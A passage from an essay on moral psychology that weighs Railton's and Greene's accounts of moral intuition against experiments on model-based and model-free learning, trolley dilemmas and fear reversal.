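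Railton thinks the gap closed quickly because the students had no driver whose character they had to judge. A simpler explanation is that they had favoured themselves and corrected this once they noticed it. The car cases also involve no pushing, so a theory based on a cached value for violence wouldn't predict a lasting reluctance either.

### Studies of the people who would push

Research outside the classroom gives the students' distrust some support. Railton cites studies by Bartels and Pizarro and by Gao and Tang, which found that people who approve of pushing tend to score higher on measures of psychopathy. Kahane and others found the same, and also found that these people tend to score lower on altruism. In a study by Duke and Bègue, people with more alcohol in their blood were more likely to approve of sacrifices of this kind.

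This evidence is about people who endorse pushing in an imaginary case, not people who actually push. It suggests that suspicion of someone who pushes would be right more often than chance, but it doesn't show how much less we should trust that person. When 41% of a class endorses pushing, unusual callousness can't explain most of those answers.

A study by Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum comes closer to Railton's claim. In his summary, they found that people's judgments about sacrificial dilemmas depended partly on the personality traits they implicitly attributed to the agent, as he would predict. But a statistical link between judgments of the act and judgments of the agent could also arise if people disliked the act first and thought badly of the agent as a result. The best test would therefore vary what people know about the agent while keeping the act the same.

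Studies of brain activity and visual imagery provide less direct evidence. Railton notes that in Greene's scans, dilemmas like Footbridge produced more activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that people use to imagine situations and other minds. Amit and Greene found that people became more willing to approve of sacrificing one person to save others when a second task interfered with visualising. Railton takes this to mean that the task disrupted a rich simulation of the push and left only a comparison of numbers. But the mental picture of the push might instead trigger a cached value, in which case blocking the picture would have the same effect.

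Greene draws a less flattering lesson from work on trust and moral judgment, including a paper by Everett, Pizarro and Crockett. He suggests that people may use moral judgments to advertise themselves as reliable partners, even when this does more harm than good. If so, a good causal model of how the person will look to others could produce the refusal to push, but that would not show that the five deserve to die.

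### Greene's reply on Bus

Greene was responding to an article Railton published in 2014, and he describes a slightly different version of Bus, in which the person who pushes saves himself as well as the other passengers. In the 2017 version above, the person who pushes is safe either way, so self-preservation can't explain why most of the students approved.

Greene's main reply, which applies to both versions, is that the push in Bus may trigger much the same negative feeling as the push in Footbridge, but the context may make the feeling easy to override or defuse. He adds that he would feel better about letting the man fall into the bomber than about pushing him, and better still about knocking both men off the bus as a side effect of pulling a lever. This suggests that, for him at least, force and intention still matter in Bus.

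The reply is reasonable, but it needs an explanation of why the context helps so much in Bus when five lives are at stake in both cases. Greene concedes that emotional responses may be sensitive to features nobody has studied yet. The more features he allows, the closer he comes to Railton's description of the response, though he would still trace the response to past reward and punishment. Researchers could investigate by measuring people's bodily reactions while they imagine each push, as Cushman and colleagues did with pretend attacks. A strong reaction in both cases would suggest that people override the feeling in Bus, while a weak one in Bus would suggest that the feeling itself depends on the context.

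### A bad sign and a wrong act

Even an accurate inference about someone's character doesn't settle whether their act is right. People can do the right thing from bad motives, and a callous stranger who pushes in Footbridge still saves five lives. Railton accepts that having an undesirable motive is not a decisive reason to let the five die. He claims that a sense of something amiss in the person who pushes may be more than blind habit.

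Greene illustrates the problem with a comic example, in which a rat that has eaten its fill keeps pressing a lever for food it doesn't want. The rat explains that any rat who could sit unmoved beside such a lever must lack virtue. It may be right that only an odd rat would feel no urge to press, since normal training produces the urge, but pressing is still pointless. In the same way, reluctance to push could be a reliable sign of normal feelings even if those feelings are cached values that don't take into account the five people pushing would save.

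Railton's theory predicts that if people condemn the push because of what it reveals about the person, favourable evidence about that person should soften their verdict. They should think less badly of a push by a nurse known for her kindness, who shook with horror as she did it, than of the same push by a stranger who felt nothing. If they trusted the nurse completely and still judged her act just as wrong as the stranger's, their verdict would have to come from something other than their model of her character.

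## Experiments on how people learn and make moral judgments

Railton's polls recorded his students' verdicts but not how they had learned to reach them. Other researchers have studied that learning, usually with a game that psychologists developed for choices about money. Most of these experiments found some sign that people used a causal model, but few tested whether they did so intuitively or by thinking the problem through.

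### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues gave 17 people the full version of the two-step task. In each round, the player first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own coloured screen seven times in ten and to the other symbol's screen three times in ten. On either screen, the player chose between two more symbols, each with some chance of paying money. The odds of reaching each screen stayed the same for all 201 rounds, but the chances of payment drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

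As in the simpler version that Wang's network played, the two kinds of learner respond in opposite ways after a rare link:

| What happened last round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual link, win | Repeats the first choice | Repeats it |
| Rare link, win | Repeats it | Switches |
| Usual link, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare link, no win | Switches | Repeats it |

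Real players only tend to choose in these ways, so researchers look at how often they repeat a choice. If a win makes repetition more likely whichever link occurred, that suggests model-free learning, whereas an effect that depends on the link suggests model-based learning. Daw and colleagues found both patterns. When they fitted a formula that mixes the two kinds of value, the median player's weights were 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones.

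They also scanned the players' brains. Researchers had long associated the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, with model-free prediction errors. Its activity reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, with more weight on the model-based ones in players whose choices were more model-based. This supports the suggestion by Gershman, Markman and Otto that the two systems are intertwined.

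The task amounts to a running test of outcome revaluation, so a player with only a successor representation could pass it.

### Planning with the wrong model

*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) showed that a player who plans every move can still look partly model-free when the player's model of the game is wrong. Feher da Silva and Hare had simulated several such players in an earlier poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018). One always planned ahead but learned much more from outcomes that followed a usual link than a rare one, with learning rates of 0.8 and 0.2.

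To see why this player looks model-free, call the first two symbols A and B, and suppose both screens start with a value of 0 and a win is worth 1. The player picks A, goes to the usual screen and wins, so that screen's value rises to 0.8. A leads there 70% of the time and B 30%, so A is now worth 0.56 and B 0.24, which puts A ahead by 0.32. If the player had won after a rare link instead, the other screen's value would have risen only to 0.2. A would then be worth 0.06 and B 0.14, which would put A behind by 0.08. Averaged over the two kinds of round, a win puts A ahead by 0.12. In the standard analysis, this average effect counts as a sign of model-free learning, although the player never used a cached value for A.

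Real players may make mistakes of this kind. Feher da Silva and Hare gave 45 people new instructions that presented the game as a story about a magic carpet or a spaceship and explained the rare links. The median weight on model-based values was 0.76 in one version and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.39 for Daw's players and 0.27 for 206 players in other researchers' later experiment, all using the same analysis. But the effect of a good story may be smaller than this difference. When 59 students later received the magic-carpet instructions, their choices again looked like a mixture of model-based and model-free learning, and leaving out those who had misunderstood the task made little difference.

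By contrast, Castro-Rodrigues and Akam (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified version of the task with fixed links and almost no explanation, leaving them to work out the rules. In the first 300 rounds, a reward made people repeat their first choice, with no clear sign that the link mattered. After 900 rounds, only 10 of the 67 were using model-based values. When the researchers then explained the task to some of the volunteers, model-based choice increased strongly. They also tried to fit three kinds of mistaken planner to the choices made before the explanation, and all three fitted worse than the standard formulas. Mistaken models therefore probably don't explain all apparently model-free choice, at least when people have to learn a game from scratch.

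Even in the first session, the volunteers pressed the second key faster after a usual link (399 milliseconds) than after a rare one (514 milliseconds). They had begun to expect what normally came next, but their choices showed no clear sign that they used this knowledge. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) found the same gap between knowledge and choice by recording how people moved a mouse. A person can apparently have an unconscious model of what leads to what and still not use it to evaluate acts. Railton relies on evidence that people have rich models of the social world, but that evidence doesn't show whether their moral intuitions are based on those models.

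These results also make it harder to treat model-based choice in the two-step task as intuitive, because it mostly appeared once people could put the rules of the game into words.

### Learning to avoid hurting a stranger

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) replaced the money with painful electric shocks. They analysed data from 36 people, who each made 272 choices in a brain scanner. Shocks built up for the participant in some blocks and for a stranger in others, and at the end each person received a tenth of their total. Participants had practised with other pictures, so they already knew how the links worked.

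Participants were somewhat more model-free when choosing for the stranger than for themselves (t = −2.31, p = 0.027). The difference came from the rounds that ended in a shock. Participants were more likely to abandon their first choice if the shock had gone to the stranger, even when a rare link had led to it. After rounds without a shock, they behaved much the same for both.

The model-based part of their behaviour was about equally strong whether people chose for themselves or for the stranger. The model-free part was stronger when they chose for the stranger, because they reacted more strongly to having just caused pain. This lowered the estimated weight on model-based values from 0.55 when people chose for themselves to 0.45 when they chose for the stranger, since the weight measures the model-based share of the two influences.

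Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people prioritize learning to automatically avoid acts that hurt others, much as they learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers. They also considered the explanation that people make less effort for strangers. But participants responded more to the stranger's shocks than to their own, whereas people who didn't care would probably have responded less. Participants also took as long to choose for the stranger as for themselves, and rated the stranger's shocks as just as unpleasant as their own.

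It is harder to rule out that participants relied on a mistaken model. For example, a participant who suspects that some pictures are unlucky may act on that suspicion more quickly when someone else will suffer. Lockwood and colleagues found that their formula fitted choices for the stranger no worse than choices for the participant. This is only modest reassurance, because the planners that Feher da Silva and Hare simulated also looked like mixtures in this kind of analysis. Lockwood and colleagues accept that people's sensitivity to the stranger's pain might reflect a slightly more complex model.

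The researchers then compared these choices with moral judgments. Participants who most strongly rejected harming one person to help several were also the most model-free when choosing for the stranger (r = 0.37, p = 0.026), as Cushman's and Crockett's theories predict. Participants also judged 23 harmful acts, which varied in how much suffering they would cause and how unpleasant they would be to perform. The judgments of people who switched more after hurting the stranger tended to follow the victim's suffering, and sensitivity to the unpleasantness of the act had no reliable connection with model-free learning. This fits Cushman's theory less well, because it predicts that people whose judgments follow the unpleasantness of the act should be the model-free learners.

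Lockwood and colleagues point out that model-free learning responds directly to recent results, so it may make people more attentive to suffering. This explanation is reasonable, but it undermines the idea that we can tell which process someone uses by asking whether they care about acts or results. Both comparisons were exploratory, and with 36 people, neither gives firm evidence.

None of these choices was much like Footbridge. The pictures were morally neutral, and nobody asked the participants whether picking one of them was wrong. The experiment shows that another person's pain can train cached values, which is an important part of Cushman's theory, but not that such values produce people's judgments of right and wrong.

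In *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023) made the conflict more explicit by having people learn to choose between money for themselves and shocks for someone else. A model that keeps separate expectations for each kind of result and combines them at their current value fitted people's choices better than one that stores a single combined value from the past.

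This difference affects how a learner responds when an outcome changes value. Suppose a button earns you £2 and gives a stranger a shock that you mind as much as losing £3. If you stored only the total, −£1, it won't change when you learn that the stranger is now wearing an insulating glove. If you stored the money and the shock separately, you can set the shock to 0, and the button is immediately worth +£2. The better-fitting learner would therefore pass a test of outcome revaluation. It could do so without a full causal model, because it only needs to know which results usually follow each button.

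### A railway dilemma with 125 rounds

Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, built a two-step task in which the first choice is itself a moral dilemma. Participants imagined working for a railway company and had to send a runaway wagon carrying explosives and dangerous germs left or right at a junction.

A city's water reservoir was on the left. If the wagon exploded there, about 100 people would catch a disease that kills 2% of its victims, so the expected number of deaths was two. A colleague was working on a closed track on the right, and the wagon would probably kill him. The company had told its employees always to obey closure signs. Going left obeyed the rules against killing and against disobeying orders, while going right was better by a simple count of lives. Either choice could turn out well, because the wagon might stay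 intact or the colleague might jump clear. The chance of a good outcome changed gradually from round to round.

The equivalent of the rare link was an unreliable computer, which sent the wagon down the wrong track 30% of the time and displayed an error symbol when it did. Suppose a participant chooses the colleague's track, an error sends the wagon to the reservoir, and nobody gets hurt. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a good result worth +1, a model-free learner raises the value of choosing the colleague's track from 0 to 0.5. A model-based learner instead raises the value of the wagon being at the reservoir to 0.5, and then works out both choices:

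Colleague's track: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

Reservoir: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

Tahmasebi and colleagues assume that people mix the two kinds of value, with a weight *w* on the model-based ones, and that a softmax function turns the totals into a probability. If we set the parameter that controls how decisive people are to 2, the formula gives these predictions for the next round:

| Weight on model-based values | Chance of choosing the colleague's track again |
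|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.45 | 59% |
| 1 | 40% |

In the experiment, 130 people from Britain and the United States each played 125 rounds. They chose the colleague's track 56% of the time. They repeated their last choice slightly more often after a good result than after a bad one (p = 0.023), which suggests model-free learning. This effect depended on whether the computer had made an error (p = 0.005), which suggests model-based learning. The average weight on model-based values was 45%. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that most participants, and perhaps all, used both methods.

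These results may not mean that people combined the two methods. When the computer had obeyed, people repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good result and 87.0% after a bad one. When it had made an error, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%. A mixture of the two methods could produce this pattern if their opposite effects happened to cancel out after errors, but so could a person who ignored whatever followed an error. That person might be a planner who thinks errors are flukes, or a model-free learner who doesn't credit or blame their own choice for what the computer did. Either would show both statistical effects while using only one method.

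The 45% figure is also weaker evidence about individuals than it seems. The researchers fitted the formula to each participant separately, assuming at the start that every weight between 0 and 1 was equally likely. When a person's choices contain little information, this method gives an estimate close to 50%. That was probably the case for many participants, since people repeated their previous choice in almost nine rounds out of ten regardless of what had happened.

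It is also unclear what participants were learning. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe the choice as one between two strategies, following moral rules and weighing costs and benefits. But the dilemma was the same in every round, so participants may just have been learning whether to press the left or right key. The researchers acknowledge this and are planning versions with varied dilemmas.

In a pilot study, 67% of people said that someone who always followed their gut feelings would choose the reservoir. This shows what people believe about gut feelings, but not whether participants in the main experiment were following theirs. Those participants had read a full explanation of the computer's errors and practised for 30 rounds, so those who planned had ample opportunity to do so consciously.

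### Learning when to trust a rule

An earlier, larger project also used varied dilemmas. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) report four experiments with 2,328 people in all. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and a simple weighing of costs and benefits favoured the other. After each decision, they read what had happened. For about half the participants in the first experiment, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly. For the rest, the outcomes were reversed.

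People moved towards whichever strategy worked better. Where weighing costs and benefits worked better, the share choosing the option it favoured rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last. Where following rules worked better, the share choosing the cost-benefit option fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. Because the rule sometimes favoured acting and sometimes favoured doing nothing, participants couldn't succeed by learning to say yes or no. Maier and colleagues used computer models of the choices to argue that many people had learned about the strategies in general. What these people learned also carried over to decisions about donating real money, and to a further experiment that participants thought different researchers were running.

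If this is right, people can cache a value for a way of deciding as well as for an act. Cushman's idea that people form habits of applying rules is similar. A person's intuition that lying is wrong might then be strong partly because of what happened when they broke promises or ignored other rules, even if they have rarely been caught in a lie.

Maier and colleagues compared model-free and model-based versions of this learning. Their model-based version estimates how likely each strategy is to produce a good result, which is simpler than a causal model of people and acts. Suppose it starts as if it had seen one good and one bad result from following rules. After three more good results, it puts the chance of another at 4/5. A model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.5 would raise its value for following rules from 0 to 0.875 over the same three results. Both learners come to favour rules,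 but neither represents why rules worked. The model-based learner could adjust if good results became less valuable, but it couldn't predict which new dilemmas would be exceptions.

When participants who said they had used the outcomes were asked how, most seemed unaware of what the researchers were manipulating. One thought the outcomes were unpredictable and tried to ignore them. People may therefore learn to rely more on rules without realising it. But their verdicts needn't have been intuitive, since participants read each dilemma and could think about it before choosing.

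What people learn from a result also depends on which part of it they notice, so two people could develop opposite intuitions from the same results. In a talk summarised in UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), Lieder reports that people who focus on how their past acts affected distant strangers come to give strangers more weight, while those who focus mainly on their own group become more tribal. Guided reflection on the most important consequences of a past decision reduced this bias.

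### Verdicts that follow how a case works

In these games people adjust their choices over many rounds. Single judgments of new cases provide a different kind of evidence, because people can't have learned them by trial and error. If the judgments change whenever the causal structure of a case changes, people are probably representing that structure.

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a computer model that infers what someone intended from what they did. The model represents a situation as a diagram of choices, events and values, and compares the person's actual choice with the one they would have made if part of the diagram had been different. In Switch, for example, a bystander who wants to save lives would leave the lever alone if the five workers were already safe, so saving them must be part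 of what he intends. He would still pull it if the sidetrack were empty, so he doesn't intend the death of the one. In Footbridge, he would have no reason to push the man if the trolley could not hit him, so he must intend the collision.

The model then uses the results and the inferred intentions to predict how permissible people will find the act. It accounted well for judgments of intention and permissibility in familiar trolley cases and in new ones. Mikhail's act trees also distinguish means from side effects, but in this model the distinction follows from a general account of how people choose. The work is therefore good evidence that a causal model of agents can reproduce the pattern of people's verdicts. But the close fit doesn't show how people reach those verdicts, which could still come partly from a cached aversion to anyone who intends harm.

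Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied acts that are harmless when one person does them but would be disastrous if everyone did. People object to such acts by asking "What if everybody did that?" The researchers proposed that people answer this question by imagining what would happen if everyone who wanted to do the act felt free to do it.

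A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this produces a verdict. Suppose a new fishing hook gives each user an extra catch worth 1, but if more than five people use it, the fish in the lake die out and the village loses 100. Anna wants to use the hook, and in both of the following cases nobody else will. In the first case, two other villagers would like to use it, so if everyone interested did, the total would be 3 × 1 = 3. In the second, nineteen others would like to, so the total would be 20 × 1 − 100 = −80. The model therefore predicts that people will accept Anna's use of the hook in the first case and condemn it in the second.

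Anna's own use of the hook adds 1 in either village, and no rule covers the hook. A learner that predicts only the results of Anna's act would approve of it in both. A cached value couldn't distinguish the villages either, since nobody has experience with the hook and the act is the same in both. Levine and her colleagues found that adults' judgments followed the logic of universalization without prompting, and children showed a similar pattern.

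This is some of the clearest evidence that moral judgments can draw on a causal model, because people have to represent how the number of users would affect the fish. But it doesn't quite fit the definition of model-based evaluation, in which people value an act by predicting its results. The collapse of the fish stock isn't a predicted result of Anna's act, because the others won't join in. People seem able to use a causal model for more than one kind of moral evaluation.

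It is less clear that people intuitively consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They could be reasoning step by step without being prompted, and even children hear adults ask, "What if everyone did that?" To distinguish intuition from step-by-step reasoning, researchers could vary the number of people interested in the action while participants answer quickly and keep something else in mind.

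### Quick verdicts under mental load

In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2019) had participants answer each sacrificial dilemma twice. Participants gave their first answer before a deadline while another task occupied their memory, then answered again with as much time as they wanted. Greene's theory suggests that people who end up choosing to save more lives will often start by quickly refusing the sacrifice and then overrule that response.

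In four experiments, however, over 70% of final answers that favoured saving more people followed a first answer that had also favoured it. Bago and De Neys concluded that people can have competing intuitions, one against causing the harm and another in favour of the greater good, and that the stronger one usually determines their answer.

The result is compatible with the earlier finding, cited in support of Greene, that a second mental task interferes with judgments that weigh costs and benefits, because mental load could make such judgments slower or less common without preventing them. But it is evidence against treating a willingness to sacrifice one person as a sign of conscious reasoning. Maier and colleagues likewise accept that people rely intuitively on both moral rules and the weighing of costs and benefits. The brain scans that first linked these verdicts to reasoning may also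 be weak evidence. Mikhail had already questioned how Greene's team sorted its dilemmas in *Universal moral grammar*. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* goes further and argues that the scans seem to support the theory only because the researchers built its assumptions into the analysis.

A quick preference for saving five people may not come from model-based evaluation, even though it responds to the predicted results. Most people have learned that saving more lives is better, so a participant could choose by comparing the two numbers on the screen, without modelling the trolley, the bridge or the man. Researchers could check this by putting the same numbers into a story where the sacrifice can't work, for example because the trolley is too heavy for a body to stop. Participants who only compare numbers would still approve of the sacrifice, unlike those who use a causal model.

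Even a quick answer under cognitive load may be conscious, because it takes very little time to think that five is more than one. Self-reports can't settle whether an answer was conscious either, though *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* usefully separates reliance on rules, cost-benefit reasoning, intuition and deliberation, so someone can score highly on both intuition and cost-benefit reasoning.

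### Which tests researchers have run

Each of these experiments covers part of what a test of model-based intuition would require.

| Test | Closest moral experiments | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome revaluation | Lockwood and colleagues; Tahmasebi and colleagues; Fornari and colleagues | A check that participants weren't planning consciously |
| Transition revaluation | Fornari and colleagues, in part | A change of links that people learn about before they choose again |
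| New cases with a different causal structure | Levine and her colleagues on universalization | The same judgments under time pressure and load |
| Inferring intentions from acts | Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Evidence that the inference is quick and changes the verdict |
| Time pressure and mental load | Bago and De Neys | A change in what the act leads to |
| Retraining during a quiet interval | None of these | The whole test |

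The most important gap in the moral experiments is the lack of a test using transition revaluation, which changes the links between steps in a task. Such a test can distinguish a causal model from a stored record of where acts usually lead. In the moral two-step tasks, the links stayed the same throughout. Fornari and colleagues studied how people adapt when choices start leading to different results, but a model-free learner can also adapt after enough new trials. In a non-moral task, Momennejad and colleagues distinguished a causal model from a stored record by showing people the changed links without letting them make the first move again.

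Researchers could fill part of this gap by adapting the test with Ben's rewired button to the railway task. After learning which track tended to turn out better, participants would watch a few empty wagons pass with the wiring reversed, so that the left key usually sent the wagon right. They would then choose a track quickly while holding a string of letters in memory. If they immediately swapped keys and couldn't say why, this would be much better evidence for a model-based moral intuition than any existing experiment provides. If they pressed the old key and then wished they hadn't, cached values would be the more likely explanation.

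## Whether a causal model removes the limits

A moral intuition could be unreliable even if an experiment showed that it was model-based. A causal model makes an intuition more trustworthy only if the model removes the problems that make cached values misleading.

Greene thinks learning produces good intuitions only with good data and a good trainer. Good data are past cases similar enough to the ones the learner will face. A good trainer is any person or thing that gives feedback in line with what the learner ultimately values. His examples include four ways a learned response can fail, and a causal model helps with some more than others.

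### Four ways a learned response can fail

A cached value does not reflect a change in an act's result or in the value of that result. Revaluation tests use both kinds of change.

A learned response can also fail when nothing has changed, because past experience didn't include situations like the new one. Greene points out that someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly at ice fishing in Manitoba. Footbridge mainly raises this problem of unrepresentative experience. Pushing people is as dangerous as it was when the bystander was a child, but he has never come across a push that saved five lives.

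Finally, the feedback may be misaligned, meaning that rewards and punishments don't track what is valuable. A fishing instructor might praise trainees for every large fish they land, although their employer needs fish that will sell. The trainees would become skilled at catching large fish rather than fish that sell, however many waters they practised in.

Inborn responses have the same limits. Greene treats evolution as trial and error over a longer period, so an animal born with a fear of predators benefits from its ancestors' experience. But the fear is only useful if the animal's world resembles the one its ancestors lived in.

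The table below shows which learners each limit affects. An explicit model is a causal model that the person can consciously inspect and revise.

| Limit | Cached value | Successor representation | Closed model | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act now leads elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes, until experience corrects it | No, once the person believes the news |
| The result has changed in value | Yes | No | No | No |
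| Experience was unrepresentative | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, but the person can fill known gaps |
| Feedback was misaligned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The successor representation lets a learner adjust only to changed values. Momennejad and colleagues describe it as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit", because the learner still relies on a record of where its old choices led.

A causal model helps when a person's experience is unrepresentative, because it can combine facts the person learned separately. In the darkroom case, it combines what curtains do with what light does to film. But a model can't use facts the person never learned, and it may contain false generalisations. For example, a child who has met only friendly dogs may confidently predict that the next dog will enjoy a hug.

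The entry for a closed model and changed values also needs a qualification, because the model escapes this limit only if the new value is fed into it. Hunger automatically changes how much a rat wants food, but a new conviction may not change a person's feelings so easily. Someone who decided yesterday that fish can suffer may still feel nothing when they see a net full of fish.

### A learner with a closed model

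The earlier push example compared a learner with a cached value to one that can revise its model when it hears news. A third learner, with a closed model, has seen the same ten pushes end in injury, so it predicts injury with certainty and values pushing at 1 × (−10) = −10.

| What happens | Cached value | Closed model | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pushes end in injury | −8.93 | −10 | −10 |
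| Somebody then says that this push leads to a result worth +4 | −8.93 | −10 | +4 |
| Instead, injury comes to matter less and is worth only −2 | −8.93 | −2 | −2 |

The closed model still predicts injury after the news about the rescue, a limit it shares with the cached value. But when injury comes to matter less, the model's value for the push changes immediately, while the cached value changes only with more pushes, reaching −4.27 after five and −2.74 after ten.

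Experience can correct a closed model, though not always quickly. Suppose it estimates the chance of each result by counting past cases. After ten injuries and *n* rescues, it values the push at:

(−100 + 4n) / (10 + n)

This turns positive only on the 26th rescue, whereas the cached value turns positive on the sixth because its update rule gives recent cases more weight. A closed model would learn much faster if it included the approaching car. It could then treat pushing someone out of danger as a separate kind of case, and might expect a rescue after seeing only one.

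A closed model can also use new facts about a particular case, just as a speaker with a fixed grammar can understand new sentences. A reader's model of physics and people can use the facts that there are five workers, a trolley and a large man on a bridge, but its general rules can't be corrected.

This creates a problem in Footbridge, where, by stipulation, the man's body will stop the trolley. A closed model of everyday physics may not incorporate that stipulation. If the model gives the body a 10% chance of stopping the trolley and each life counts as 1, the push is worth 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5. With the stipulation, it is worth 5 − 1 = +4. An intuition based on the 10% estimate could be right about real bridges but wrong about the imaginary one, even though it comes from a causal model that includes all six people.

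### The poisoned rat and the persuasive prosecutor

Greene illustrates misaligned feedback with a rat whose favourite food contains a poison it can't detect. The poison builds up slowly and eventually kills the rat, but until then every meal tastes good and none makes it ill. The rat has plenty of experience in a stable environment, but the food it finds rewarding is bad for it.

All four learners would keep eating. The cached value of eating stays high because every meal is rewarding. A successor representation correctly predicts how often the rat will reach the food, then multiplies that number by the pleasure of eating. A closed model and an explicit model both correctly predict a tasty meal but not the death.

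Greene thinks a rat with a model is still closer to a solution. If it understood English, somebody could tell it about the poison, and it would only have to add one more result to its model. But he also notes that the rat is doomed if it can't add this information. A rat with such a closed model would therefore be in nearly as much danger as one with a cached value, and even a rat with an explicit model would be safe only after somebody warned it.

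The rat mainly lacks a fact, since it presumably already wants to live. The problem in Greene's other example, which comes from Railton's 2014 article, is harder to fix. A defence lawyer in a murder trial senses that she is losing the jury despite her strong evidence. She abandons her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Railton used the story to show that intuition can draw on wide experience and steer someone away from a habit.

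The defendant in the story belongs to a disadvantaged minority. Greene imagines a prosecutor who reads the jury even better than the defence lawyer does. The prosecutor subtly appeals to the jurors' fears and prejudices, obscures just enough of the evidence, and gets them to convict an innocent man. Greene concludes that Railton's original story shows the power of socially effective intuition, which in that case happened to serve a good cause.

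The prosecutor's causal model could be excellent. Years in similar courtrooms have given him representative experience, and he may know exactly how jurors will hear a phrase and how it will affect their verdict. But if his career has rewarded convictions whether or not the defendants were guilty, his intuitions will favor whatever wins convictions. More information might not help, because he may already know that the defendant is innocent.

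He would also pass a well-known test of intuitive expertise. Greene cites a 2009 article in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein recommend asking how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. These are good questions for judging whether someone's intuitions predict events accurately, but they don't cover what the person uses the predictions for.

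Feedback from other people often rewards fitting in. Greene suggests that a sensitive learner may discover that believing in climate change, or doubting it, is not very rewarding among their neighbours. A learner with a better causal model of those neighbours would discover this more easily.

Railton accepted much of this in 2014, writing that "statistical learning and empathy are not magic" and that biased experience leads to biased responses. In his view, people's models also represent how others experience harm, which offers some protection against such bias. A juror who imagined an innocent man's years in prison would have a reason to question her fear of him. But the prosecutor will encourage her to imagine the victim's suffering instead, and her empathy may then make her more willing to convict.

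### Greene's argument about unconscious models

In a footnote, Greene allows that model-based moral intuitions would escape some of the limits of cached values. He argues that they would nevertheless have similar limits. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Intuitive models work unconsciously.
- Reasoning can't directly inspect or adjust a model that works unconsciously.
- Intuitive models are therefore inflexible when the person has to make a judgment.

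The conclusion applies to the moment of judgment, because Greene accepts that intuitions, which he compares to a camera's automatic settings, can be very flexible while they are forming.

The argument proves less than he wants, because a model can respond to change without help from reasoning. Railton reports that rats that don't hear the food tray open can turn round at once and try the other arm of the maze. The premises support only the narrower conclusion that an unconscious model can't directly use corrections that reach the person through words or argument. This is still a serious limit in moral philosophy, where people learn about unusual cases almost entirely through words.

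Even the narrower conclusion depends on the claim that reasoning can't adjust unconscious processes, which Greene supports with the example of grammar. Research on fear and reading gives some idea of how far this claim is true.

### Fear that changes on instruction

In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016) tested whether words can change a fear response. They showed 68 people pictures of two angry men. A mild electric shock followed one face about a third of the time and never followed the other. The faces swapped roles three times. The researchers told 30 of them about the arrangement and announced each swap, but left the other 38 to learn from the shocks. They measured fear by skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.

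After each announcement, both faces appeared at least twice before a shock followed the newly dangerous one. The main analysis covered the 20 people in each group whose skin had responded more to the dangerous face before the first swap. Among those who heard the announcements, this difference reversed before any new shock (t = 3.50, p = 0.0024).

The researchers measured the reversal with a learning rule much like the one for cached values. They added a number, ρ, for how far the expectations attached to the two faces trade places after an announcement, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete swap. The best fit for the instructed group as a whole was 0.943. At that value, an announcement would change expected values of 0.30 and 0 to about 0.02 and 0.28. When the researchers fitted each person separately, the average was only 0.69, and people varied widely.

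These results show that words can quickly change a bodily response that people don't reason their way into. They are weaker evidence that the words corrected an unconscious process. Brain scans showed that activity in the striatum and the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the announcements, while activity in the amygdala, a region involved in detecting threats, kept tracking the shocks. The old pattern of amygdala activity persisted most strongly in people whose skin responses changed least. A conscious expectation of shock may therefore have produced the new response by a separate route, leaving an older association in place.

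Something similar could happen in Footbridge. Greene cites a brain-imaging study he ran with Amitai Shenhav. It linked the amygdala to how bad people felt about an act, and part of the prefrontal cortex to weighing that feeling against the lives saved. If these regions work the same way in both tasks, hearing that the push will save five people could change the weighing without making the push feel less bad.

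This comparison is tentative. Atlas and colleagues suggest that the amygdala may track how reliably a face predicts shocks, which is different from how bad the face is. In one analysis, the amygdala's failure to reverse was not significant when they averaged over the whole region. They also cite research in which a verbal warning activated the amygdala in people who received no shocks.

The experiment was a demanding test in one respect, because earlier research had found that fear of angry faces is relatively hard to change by instruction. But it was also easy in that participants only had to swap two familiar expectations and could keep the new rule in mind throughout. Correcting a model of how people and physical objects behave may be much harder.

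### Grammar that changes slowly

Studies of reading provide better evidence about Greene's own example, but most of them test whether people learn from new sentences, not whether they can change their grammar when told to.

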